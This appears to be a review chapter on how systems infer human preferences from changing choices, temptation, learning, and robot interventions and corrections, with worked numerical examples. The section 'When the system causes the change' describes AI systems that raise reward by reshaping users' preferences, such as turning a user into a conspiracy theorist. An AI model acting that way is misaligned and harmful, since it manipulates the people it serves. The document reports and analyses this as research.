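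| Lasting change: the new preference is unrelated to the old one | 27% before, 73% now |

The standard assumption is that reversals are noise, so the two choices cancel out and their order makes no difference. Noise explains some reversals well, especially those that follow a slow first choice. But if it explained all of them, people would be just as likely to reverse a choice after a minute as after an hour.

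### Evidence that arrives late

In the basic drift-diffusion model, a decision ends when the accumulated evidence reaches a boundary, so people can't change their minds. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to explain why they do. Three people watched a patch of dots, some of which drifted left or right together while the rest moved at random. They reported the direction they saw by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as they began to move the handle.

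On some trials the hand started towards one target, curved round and finished at the other. Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and they made all three people more accurate. This is puzzling at first because the screen showed nothing new after the hand moved, so any evidence good enough to reverse the decision should have influenced it earlier.

A delay explains these changes of mind. Seeing the dots and starting to move took 300 to 400 milliseconds in total, so the dots shown in the last few hundred milliseconds came too late to affect the first decision, but the brain could still process them while the hand was moving.

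Resulaj and colleagues tested this using chance variation in the dots' motion to the left or right. Early in a trial, this variation tended to support the first choice, but just before the hand started moving it was barely related to that choice. On trials with a reversal, the early variation supported the first choice less strongly, and the late variation favoured the final choice.

In the extended model, the total keeps moving after it reaches the first boundary. If it then reaches a second boundary before a deadline, the person switches; otherwise they keep their first choice. For all three people, the best-fitting second boundary was on the other side of zero, but closer to zero than the boundary for an initial choice of that target. Reversals were most common when the first choice was wrong and the motion was moderately strong, because weak motion rarely moved the total far enough in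 time and people made few mistakes to correct when the motion was very strong.

The same model gives an update for the two drinks. If the total ends at E, the odds that tea is ahead by r, against coffee being ahead by r, are

exp(2·r·E)

Once we know the final total, the earlier choice of coffee adds no information about which drink the person prefers. With β at 1, the boundaries are at 0.5 and −0.5, so someone who takes tea straight away ends at 0.5, and the odds that they prefer tea are 2.7 to 1. If the second boundary is halfway between zero and 0.5, someone who switches to tea ends at 0.25, and the odds are 1.6 to 1. The system should therefore go with the final choice, but with less confidence than if the person had never switched.

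Resulaj and colleagues acknowledge that late evidence can't explain every change of mind. A change that depends on retrieving a memory or applying a new standard would need a more elaborate model, and choices between drinks may well involve both. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) also reports reversals that additional evidence couldn't explain. Most followed slow first responses, which suggests a separate mechanism.

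Time pressure isn't necessary for a change of mind either. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* reports that patients under no pressure to answer quickly reversed their decisions in about 10% of trials, although the evidence stayed on the screen.

The absence of a reversal is harder to interpret. Resulaj and colleagues suspect that people avoid switching when it is burdensome, and Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) found in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* that physical effort affects changes of mind. Someone who drinks the coffee they poured may now prefer tea, but not enough to boil the kettle again.

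### Values that shift between choices

In the dots experiment, the correct answer stays the same while the person works it out, but when people choose what to eat, the value they place on each option can change as they decide. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from $0 to $3. Each person then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time.

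A Boltzmann model would attribute the other 36% to noise, but the researchers found a pattern in it. When a pair came up twice, people were more likely to make the same choice both times if the two occasions were close together. Fixed values with independent noise would not produce this effect.

The researchers then tracked the changes with a simple method called Reval. It starts with the stated prices. After each choice, it raises the chosen snack's value by a fixed amount and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, then uses the new values to predict later choices. The amount that best fitted each person's choices averaged $0.18. If someone prices crisps at $1.50 and chocolate at $1.20 but picks the chocolate, an adjustment of that size lowers crisps to $1.32 and raises chocolate to $1.38, so Reval predicts that they will pick chocolate again.

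The updated values predicted choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted response times better, even though Reval doesn't use response times.

Reval fitted worse when the researchers ran it through the choices backwards, which is good evidence that people's values changed during the session. If people had fixed values all along and had only stated them badly, each choice would reveal a little more about those values without changing them, and the order of the choices shouldn't matter.

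Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people work out a snack's value while deciding, and that the value they arrive at depends on a state of mind that outlasts a single choice. Someone who sees chips may notice that they want something salty, and then favour salty snacks for a while. A drift-diffusion model in which evidence about a snack partly carries over from one choice to the next reproduced the shifts in preference without any separate effect of choosing, so the shifts don't show that choosing a snack makes people like it more.

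A learning system should therefore treat recent choices as better evidence of what someone wants now. In the 61% row of the table, the coffee still counts, but less than the tea, because the ranking may have reversed in between. The system shouldn't discard older choices, though, since a craving for salt can pass and the earlier values may return.

### Temptation

Weighting recent choices more heavily is a mistake when people regularly give in to something they would rather avoid. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes they could quit. As with the 99 days of boring work, predicting this person's choices accurately wouldn't show what they value.

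Their model of temptation uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value. A larger k means more impatience. Suppose k is 1 and each step is a day. Then $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger amount. On day 30, they face the first choice again and take the $100.

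Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner assumes they will weigh things in the future as they do now, and so makes plans they later abandon. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts their own future choices. Both choose actions by applying the Boltzmann rule to discounted rewards.

The main example is a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch is slightly nearer the starting point, and the other is on the short route to the café. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café, reaches the donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to avoid it.

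Some illustrative numbers show how this happens. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and then −6, while the café is worth 4 and then 8. Without discounting, the café wins by 12 to 4. With k at 1, and ignoring the effort of walking, the options look like this from the starting point:

| Destination | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
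| Nearer donut shop | 3 | 1.3 |
| Donut shop on the way to the café | 4 | 1.0 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 1.6 |
| Café, long route | 7 | 1.4 |

Alice takes the short route to the café because it has the highest value. But at the door of the donut shop, a donut is worth 7 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 3.3. Beth knows this will happen. For her, the short route leads to a donut worth 1.0, so the long route is the best plan she will carry out.

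Alice's route is a poor one for either goal, because she would have gone to the nearer branch for a donut and kept walking for the café. A Boltzmann model can explain her path only by assuming a lot of noise. The paper's model also allows her to be a naive planner. In that case she must value the café more than a donut, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have resisted the donut. Similarly, Beth's detour makes most sense if she values the café enough to walk further for it, but not enough to resist a donut if she passed the shop.

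Evans and colleagues also gave the model three outings by one person, who ended up at a donut shop twice and once took Beth's long route to the café. The model still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour was hard to explain otherwise. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise.

When 50 people saw the same three outings, 54% inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This is compatible with an even split. The experiment is better evidence that people don't just count choices than that they agree about what the person wanted.

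Two other experiments tested how people explain a single outing. In one, 120 participants knew that the person had accurate knowledge of the town. They had also seen two earlier outings that suggested the person preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for Beth's.

In the other, participants had none of this background and wrote their own explanations. Some suggested that Alice didn't know the nearer donut shop was open, or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. Both people and the model rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more likely than temptation. A system therefore needs a lot of information about a person before it can justifiably dismiss one of their choices as a lapse.

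As in the maze experiments, the standard was human judgement, not a true answer. The model also defines a preference as the value an option has before discounting, which favours the plan a person has at the starting point over the choice they make at the shop door. That seems right for a smoker who wants to quit, but someone who just decides on the way to lunch that a donut would be nice has good reason to object to it.

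### People and mice who are still learning

A later choice that abandons an earlier one can also be the better guide. In *Mice learn to avoid regret*, Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018) gave 31 mice an hour a day for 70 days to earn all their food in a maze with four feeding sites, each with its own flavour. At each site, a tone signalled how long the mouse would have to wait, which from day 18 was anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds. The mouse could skip the offer or enter a waiting area, where it could still quit before the food came.

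At first the mice entered most of these offers, whatever the wait, and often quit. Their entries implied that they would wait about 30 seconds, but their quits implied a lower limit. With practice they entered fewer offers with long waits, and by day 70 the two limits matched. Early on, then, their quits were a better guide than their entries to their eventual choices. The mice also entered quickly, but before skipping an offer with a long wait they increasingly paused and looked both ways.

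The mice gained no extra food from learning to quit less. By about day 32 they had already restored their food intake by running more laps, and most of the fall in quitting came later. The change in behaviour is clear, but Sweis and colleagues' conclusion that the mice were learning to avoid something like regret is an inference. In support of it, they found that mice were more likely to accept the next offer after quitting than after a skip that had used the same amount of time.

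People also change their choices as they learn, for example when they try an unfamiliar kind of music or work out how a new machine behaves. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulations to investigate whether this learning makes preferences harder to infer. They found that in some cases a learner's choices reveal more about their preferences than the choices of an expert who understands the situation but still makes random errors.

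In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana, but sometimes the results are swapped. Suppose the actions are two buttons on a machine, the person values their favourite fruit at 1 and the other fruit at −1, and β is 1.

- **The expert.** If the machine swaps the fruit 40% of the time, the apple button is only slightly better for someone who likes apples. Each press gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and two presses of the same button give 2.2 to 1. If it swaps the fruit half the time, the buttons are equivalent and the expert's choices reveal nothing.
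- **The learner.** The first press is random and reveals nothing. If an apple comes out, someone who likes apples presses the same button again with probability 73%, and someone who likes bananas does so with probability 27%. A repeat therefore gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that they like apples, however unreliable the machine is.

With a perfectly reliable machine, the expert is much more informative, since two presses of the same button give odds of 55 to 1. The learner's advantage comes from reacting to each result, so the system has to observe which fruit came out and model the person as a learner.

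Giles and Chan tested the effect of wrong assumptions about a learner on a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions. When the system treated the learner as an expert, the probability it gave to the true reward function was barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations did the most harm. Assuming a learning method somewhat different from the learner's own did much less harm, and in one typical case the probability still reached at least 20%.

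On the grid, learners could reveal more than experts when choices were noisy, with β at 2, but experts revealed more with β at 10. These learners were all simple algorithms, so the experiments show what is possible, not how informative real people are. The results do support the common practice of letting people try a task before recording their demonstrations.

### Keeping up with a lasting change

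People's preferences can also change permanently. A system then needs to keep the old choices as a record but stop using them to predict what the person wants now. How quickly it should stop depends on how often preferences change.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six of their preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 analysed events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may reflect people using the scale inconsistently. A system that inferred a major change of preference from every new job or house move would therefore usually be wrong.

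The researchers used these figures to build a test for AI assistants, with six months of simulated conversations per user. One user likes Socratic discussion at first, but after becoming a chief executive she prefers direct advice and never says so. The assistant has to pick from five replies the one that suits her now.

The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been evenly spread. All 25 showed this small bias toward the outdated option. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations.

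A test with newer models helps identify the cause. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models had trouble working out what the event implied, which better memory alone wouldn't fix. Human annotators who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 sampled questions.

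A language model can answer with an old preference even after the user has explicitly replaced it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on conversations in which users stated a preference and later changed it. When two small open-weight models answered with the old preference, a simple classifier could still detect the new one in their internal activity, giving it an average probability of over 80%, so the models had retained the update without using it. Their attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier text influences an answer, gave more weight to the old preferences. Redirecting it corrected most of these errors without retraining.

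The opposite error is to infer a lasting change from an exception. Someone who likes detailed answers may want a short one while running for a train. *CAPTURE* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual and back-and-forth changes in preference from cases where a person has two valid preferences for different contexts. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether assistants can set a preference aside when the situation calls for it, without treating it as obsolete.

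Of the 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in the data behind *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), 77% were preferences that the user kept returning to, 13% were fading, 8% were emerging and 1% were brief bursts. These figures suggest that a single departure from a long-standing preference is weak evidence of a change of mind unless the person says that something has changed.

### When the system causes the change

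All these methods are used to infer what the person wants now, on the assumption that the system should act on it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If this is temptation, the assistant should probably keep to the first instruction, but if she has changed her mind for good, it should follow the second.

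The problem gets worse if the assistant can affect which of these Alice wants. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases by extending the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning so that the person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to the system. The reward for an event can then depend on which version of the person evaluates it.

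Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so showing him the first one has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of 100. The total is 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reward at each moment will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same incentive.

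They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Preferences the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing the person into someone easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores any objections they had before they changed |
| Those they had at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy later |
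| Those they would have had without the system | Can't help them improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Those they have at each moment, but without altering how their preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those they have now, looking only one step ahead | Allows quick forms of influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgement, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
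| Every set they could come to have, acting only if none would favour inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Serving the original preferences has two problems, even though it looks like the safest way to avoid manipulation. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and will try to win him back if he later loses interest. Second, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

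The last answer in the table, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows the system to influence people only when every version of them would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, because his original self would object to the conspiracy theories. But it would also prevent a system from encouraging someone to take up exercise if they hate the idea now and would love it later. The two cases could have the same numbers, although most people would feel differently about them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone sometimes can't determine which influence is acceptable.

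Better inference wouldn't solve this problem, because Carroll and colleagues' analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change the person's current one. Even then, designers have to choose between a cautious system that often does nothing and one that relies on someone's judgement about which changes are good for people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people can help friends whose wishes change even though they have no general theory of how to do it.

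## Stopping and correcting a machine

In most of the cases so far, the system learned from what people did themselves. When a robot does the work, the person may only be watching, and the evidence comes when they step in. An intervention is the act of stopping a running machine or taking over from it. A correction is the alternative behaviour the person then supplies, such as guiding the robot's arm to a different shelf. A stop without a correction shows that something is wrong, but not what the machine should do instead.

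### The stop button as a choice

Suppose a robot is carrying a box through a living room on a route that will knock over a vase, and someone presses stop. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice between two trajectories, halting for good and carrying on as planned. This extends the off-switch game, a simple model with a single decision, to a machine partway through a task.

The system doesn't know whether the vase matters to this person, and starts with a probability of 10% that it does. Stopping is worth 0. Carrying on is worth −2 if the vase matters and 10 if it doesn't. With β at 0.5, the Boltzmann rule gives

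P(stop | vase matters) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 73%

P(stop | vase doesn't matter) = 1 / (1 + exp(5)) = 0.7%

After the Bayesian update, the probability that the vase matters rises from 10% to 92%.

Most of that rise comes from the second figure. Someone who didn't care about the vase would almost never press stop, so a stop has only one good explanation. The result is therefore very sensitive to other causes, such as the person leaning on the button or wanting quiet to answer the phone. If there is a 5% chance of such a stop whatever the robot is doing, the probability that the vase matters reaches only 59%. These presses would make up 40% of all stops, because good reasons to stop are rare in this example.

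The two trajectories are identical up to the moment of the stop. If the total reward is a sum over steps, that shared part cancels out, and the stop is evidence only about what the robot was going to do next. If someone presses the button because the robot has just broken the vase, the system will therefore attribute the stop to a fault in the rest of the plan. A person may also let a bad plan continue because stopping would be worse, for example when the robot is holding a pan over a lit stove.

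The result also depends on what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues note that once a robot can learn from several kinds of feedback, a person who turns it off has also chosen not to correct it. Suppose the person could have pushed the robot round the vase and let it finish, which would be worth 8 whether or not the vase matters. Someone worried only about the vase would usually have done that. With this third option, the probability that the vase matters, given a stop, is only 29%. A stop is now improbable whether the vase matters (1.8%) or not (0.5%), so the person may well be objecting to something the system hasn't considered.

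### Extending a push to a whole trajectory

Many robots that work near people give way when someone pushes them, then return to what they were doing. Losey and Bajcsy (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that a deliberate push is also information about how the robot should do the rest of the task. They build on a method that Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues published in 2017.

A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot needs a way to extend it to a whole trajectory. The 2017 method assumes that the person wants a smooth version of the change. It finds the trajectory that keeps the original start and end, passes through the point where the person pushed the arm, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. In Jeon and colleagues' notation, ignoring the terms that hold the ends in place, this is

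new trajectory = old trajectory + A⁻¹ × push

where A links each moment to its neighbours, so that nearby points move together.

Suppose an arm is carrying a cup across a table in ten steps, and someone pushes it down by 10 cm at the fifth. If A penalises differences between neighbouring shifts, the whole path drops by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 cm. The robot then compares the old and new trajectories on the features in its reward function. If it has a penalty θ for each centimetre of height, summed over the points on the path, the update is

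θ ← θ − α × (height of new path − height of old path)

where α sets how fast the robot learns. The total height has fallen by 50 cm, so if α is 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.5. The robot plans a lower route for the rest of the task. Had the push counted at only one point, the penalty would have risen by 0.1.

Learning from a correction goes wrong when the robot's features don't include the person's reason for making it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot's reward function covers its distance from the table, but not from people. If her push also happens to lower the arm, the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table.

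Bobu and colleagues' solution is to check whether the push makes sense as a way of changing the features the robot knows about. A later version, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), estimates a separate β for each push:

β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the actual push, ‖u\*‖ is the strength of the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k and λ are constants. Suppose height is the only feature, and someone pushes with a force of 5 sideways and 1 downwards. A downward push of 1 would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in the formula is 26 − 1 = 25. If they push 5 downwards and 1 sideways, the difference is 26 − 25 = 1. The total force is the same, but β is 25 times higher in the second case. When β is low, the robot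 makes a much smaller change to its reward function.

Bobu and colleagues stress that the robot still doesn't learn what the woman wanted. It only avoids learning something wrong, and she may have to push it again next time. Wasted effort can also come from clumsiness. If a beginner wants the cup lower but pushes at an awkward angle, the robot may largely ignore the push.

### What the moment of stepping in reveals

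A stop or a push also comes at a particular time, after a period in which the person did nothing. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug towards the edge of a table. A person watches for six time steps, then at the seventh takes hold of the arm and moves it towards the middle. Researchers have interpreted this behaviour in at least four ways.

| Reading | The six quiet steps | The takeover |
|---|---|---|
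| Silence as approval | All good enough | The robot's behaviour is no longer acceptable |
| Onset as a penalty | Five steps score 0, the sixth scores −1 | The sixth step led to the intervention |
| Cost threshold | Stepping in wasn't worth the effort | Stepping in was probably worth the effort |
| Correction extended forward | No preference recorded | The person's action is better now and for the next few steps |

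Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues took the first approach in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2022), using both interventions and their absence to constrain the robot's estimates of how good its actions are. This approach uses the long periods when nobody intervenes, which are usually most of the data. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes the moment of intervention in this approach as a threshold on how much error the person will tolerate.

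However, silence is good evidence only if the person is watching and able to act. In the vase example, if nobody presses stop, the probability that the vase matters falls from 10% to 3%. If the person is looking away half the time, it falls only to 7%. Silence is even harder to interpret when software steps in before people need to. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated agent to handle most rescues during training. Its human intervention rate averages 0.77% across five tasks, compared with 54% for an earlier system that relied on a human operator.

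*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to other steps, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to avoid the penalties. Earlier steps also get negative values because they led to the penalized one. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the sixth step with the mug has a value of −1 and the first −0.59.

This method is attractive because people don't have to be good at the task, since noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid that situation. On average, their method performed two to three times as well as the best method that copies corrections, and the advantage was larger when the corrections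 were worse. It still depends on people intervening more often when the robot is doing badly.

It also needs them to intervene at roughly the right time. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The operators knew how each video ended after the first viewing, which may explain some of the variation. But a robot can take many steps in three seconds, so the penalty would fall on a different step each time.

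Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty, but their robot learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average. It then picks the actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. Its success rate was 22% higher than with RLIF.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* (2025) takes the third approach, in which people step in when the benefit outweighs the cost. The person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. In the form that Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, the probability of an intervention is

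P(step in) = Φ((benefit − c) / σ)

where c is the cost of stepping in, σ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If c is 2 and σ is 1, a person steps in 50% of the time when the benefit is 2, but only 16% of the time when it is 1. Someone who finds intervening tiring may therefore watch in silence while the robot does things they mildly dislike. Silence still favours the robot's behaviour, but not as strongly as when stepping in is free.

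*MILE* acknowledges two weaknesses in its model. The model uses only the current state, so it can't represent someone who waits for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do.

One correction covers only one situation, and the fourth approach extends it to others. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the robot predicts where its current action would take it over the next second, and the person is shown this path. If the person intervenes, the system records a preference for their action over the robot's in the current situation and in the next several predicted ones. Training then makes the person's action more probable than the robot's in all of them.

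Choosing how far to extend a correction involves a trade-off. If a car is drifting towards a barrier, steering left is correct now and probably for the next few moments, but a full second of it might take the car off the other side of the road. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the robot can be than the person. A longer extension covers more of the dangerous situations the robot would reach, which tightens one part of the bound, but it also makes more of the recorded preferences wrong, which loosens another. In their driving simulator, the best length was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

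With a real person supervising, their method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The next best method reached 46% with 4,900 steps under human control, and Expert Intervention Learning reached 1%. All these tests were run in simulation. The method also assumes that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. The experiments below give good reason to doubt that assumption.

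### Strict with good robots, patient with bad ones

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied how 60 people supervised a real robot arm. The arm had to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could guide the arm by hand at any time. Without help, 75% of the arm's planned movements would have succeeded for half of the participants, and 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus.

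The researchers expected people to trust the better robot and miss its mistakes, and to correct the worse one too often, but they found the opposite. The last row of the table follows from the other two rows and the design of the experiment.

| | Worse robot (25% success) | Better robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
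| Uncorrected attempts that were planned failures | 26% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to people expecting a lot of a good robot and stepping in at any sign of trouble, while giving a bad one the benefit of the doubt. Jeon and colleagues mention earlier findings that fit this explanation, in which people reward and punish robots according to how well they do relative to expectations. Fatigue may also have played a part, since the worse robot needed correcting in 48 of its 64 attempts. When the arm took direct, efficient paths, people also stepped in earlier for the better robot, with an average of 14% of the path left, compared with less than 5% for the worse one.

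Anyone using a method that assumes a fixed threshold would misread both groups and conclude that the second group minded errors less, although everyone had the same task and bonus.

The last row matters most for systems that treat silence as approval. With the worse robot, people left about 5 planned failures and 16 planned successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the silent "approvals" were mistakes. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the worse robot and 7.1% for the better one, and advise more caution about silence when a robot is competent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their other results, which suggest that silence is least reliable when the robot often fails.

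The experiment also tested whether people trade effort against precision, as methods for learning from pushes assume. More effort went with more precise corrections, but only weakly, and the link was weaker still when the worse robot exaggerated its movements to make its target obvious. A hard push is therefore poor evidence that the person placed the arm exactly where they wanted it.

### When timing helps to identify the goal

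Even if the timing of people's corrections is uneven, it might still help a robot work out what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm on the same kind of task. They trained a model to use seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal, to predict when people would intervene. This model predicted interventions better than one that used only a Boltzmann measure of the path's efficiency.

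They then reversed the model to infer the goal. If an arm turns away from the red hole and someone grabs it a moment later, red is a more likely goal than if they had let it continue. The system combines this with where the person took hold and which way they started to move:

P(goal) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(position and direction | goal)^0.2

Suppose the timing favours red over blue by 3 to 1 and the first movement favours red by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are about 2.6 to 1, which gives red a probability of 72%.

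Timing improved these early inferences for interventions in the first 90% of the robot's path. Including later interventions made the combination of timing, position and direction less accurate than position and direction alone. In those later interventions the arm was usually close to the goal, so the place where the person took hold was already a good guide. Timing also added nothing once the system had the release point, because people generally let go of the arm very near the right hole. The weights may have contributed to this, since a weight of 0.2 reduces evidence of 50 to 1 from the release point to 2.2 to 1.

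Timing is therefore most useful in the first moments of a correction, when a robot could start helping before the person has finished moving it. Timing might stay useful for longer in tasks with a less obvious end point than a coloured hole, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Wang and Fitzgerald took 876 corrections from the same 120 people, leaving out those in the last 10% of the robot's path. They turned each intervention into comparisons between pairs of moments. For moments after the intervention, they assumed that the person preferred the correction to what the robot would have done. For moments before it, they assumed either that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, or that it improved to a peak and then got worse. Lower numbers are better in both columns of the table.

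| Assumption about the person's preferences | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting when they step in |
|---|---|---|
| Correction beats the plan overall | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Correction beats the plan at each point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Behaviour gets steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Behaviour peaks, then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

People's actions after stepping in were the best guide to the goal, and the robot's actions beforehand were the best guide to when people would step in. A combination of the second and third rows did well on both and beat a version of *MILE* adapted to the same data. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

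These results support inferring less from a person's silence. The third assumption requires only that each step at which the person didn't intervene was better than the next, not that it was good enough. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one, so an intervention seems to be better evidence about a recent decline than about the whole path. However, the results don't prove that people's opinions of the robot fell steadily, because the researchers also used the correct goals during training. They also didn't use the learned values to control a robot.

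### Stepping in after progress stalls

Several of these methods, and many of the simulated people used to test them, assume that an intervention is a reaction to the robot's latest action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference controller for each task and used it to estimate how good any action was.

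If people react to the latest action, the robot's actions should be worse just before an intervention than at other times. They were almost exactly as good. What differed was progress over a longer period:

progress = value now − value k steps ago

where the value of a situation is higher when the reference controller could finish the task sooner from there. People tended to step in after this value had levelled off or fallen.

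For example, a robot using a peg to search for a hole circles for eight seconds. Each small movement is about as sensible as any other, so a model that evaluates only the latest one detects no problem, but the person has been watching the robot make no progress.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting interventions on data they had kept aside.

| Prediction based on | Share of interventions found | Share of predictions that were right |
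|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8% | 8% |
| Quality of the latest action | 45% | 11% |
| Recent progress | 61% | 18% |

Progress was clearly the better guide, but more than four in five predictions based on it were wrong. In a separate test, four people supervised robots using six learning methods. Simulated people who reacted to stalled progress put the methods in the same order as the real people did, but those who reacted to the latest action did not. With only six methods and four people, the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

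The corrections were often poor. After a typical human correction, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for people's demonstrations of the task. During 30% of corrections, the robot ended up further from finishing. The assumption that a person's correction is better than the action it replaces held for only 52% to 70% of individual actions, depending on the participant, so for some people it was barely more reliable than chance.

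"Poor" here means slow by the standards of the reference controller. Some participants may have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the other side, or may have cared about handling it gently. They also controlled the arm with a device that allowed only some of its movements. These are reasons to be careful about concluding that people don't know what they want the robot to do.

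Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method gives the robot a bonus for the steps under human control, whereas RLIF penalises the step before the person takes over. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what the person did without requiring it to copy them. The researchers had to stop the bonus from spreading back to earlier steps, because the robot would otherwise learn to value the failures that led someone to rescue it. Their method achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than competing methods. When real people supervised the robot, RLIF failed to learn the tasks in the time available.

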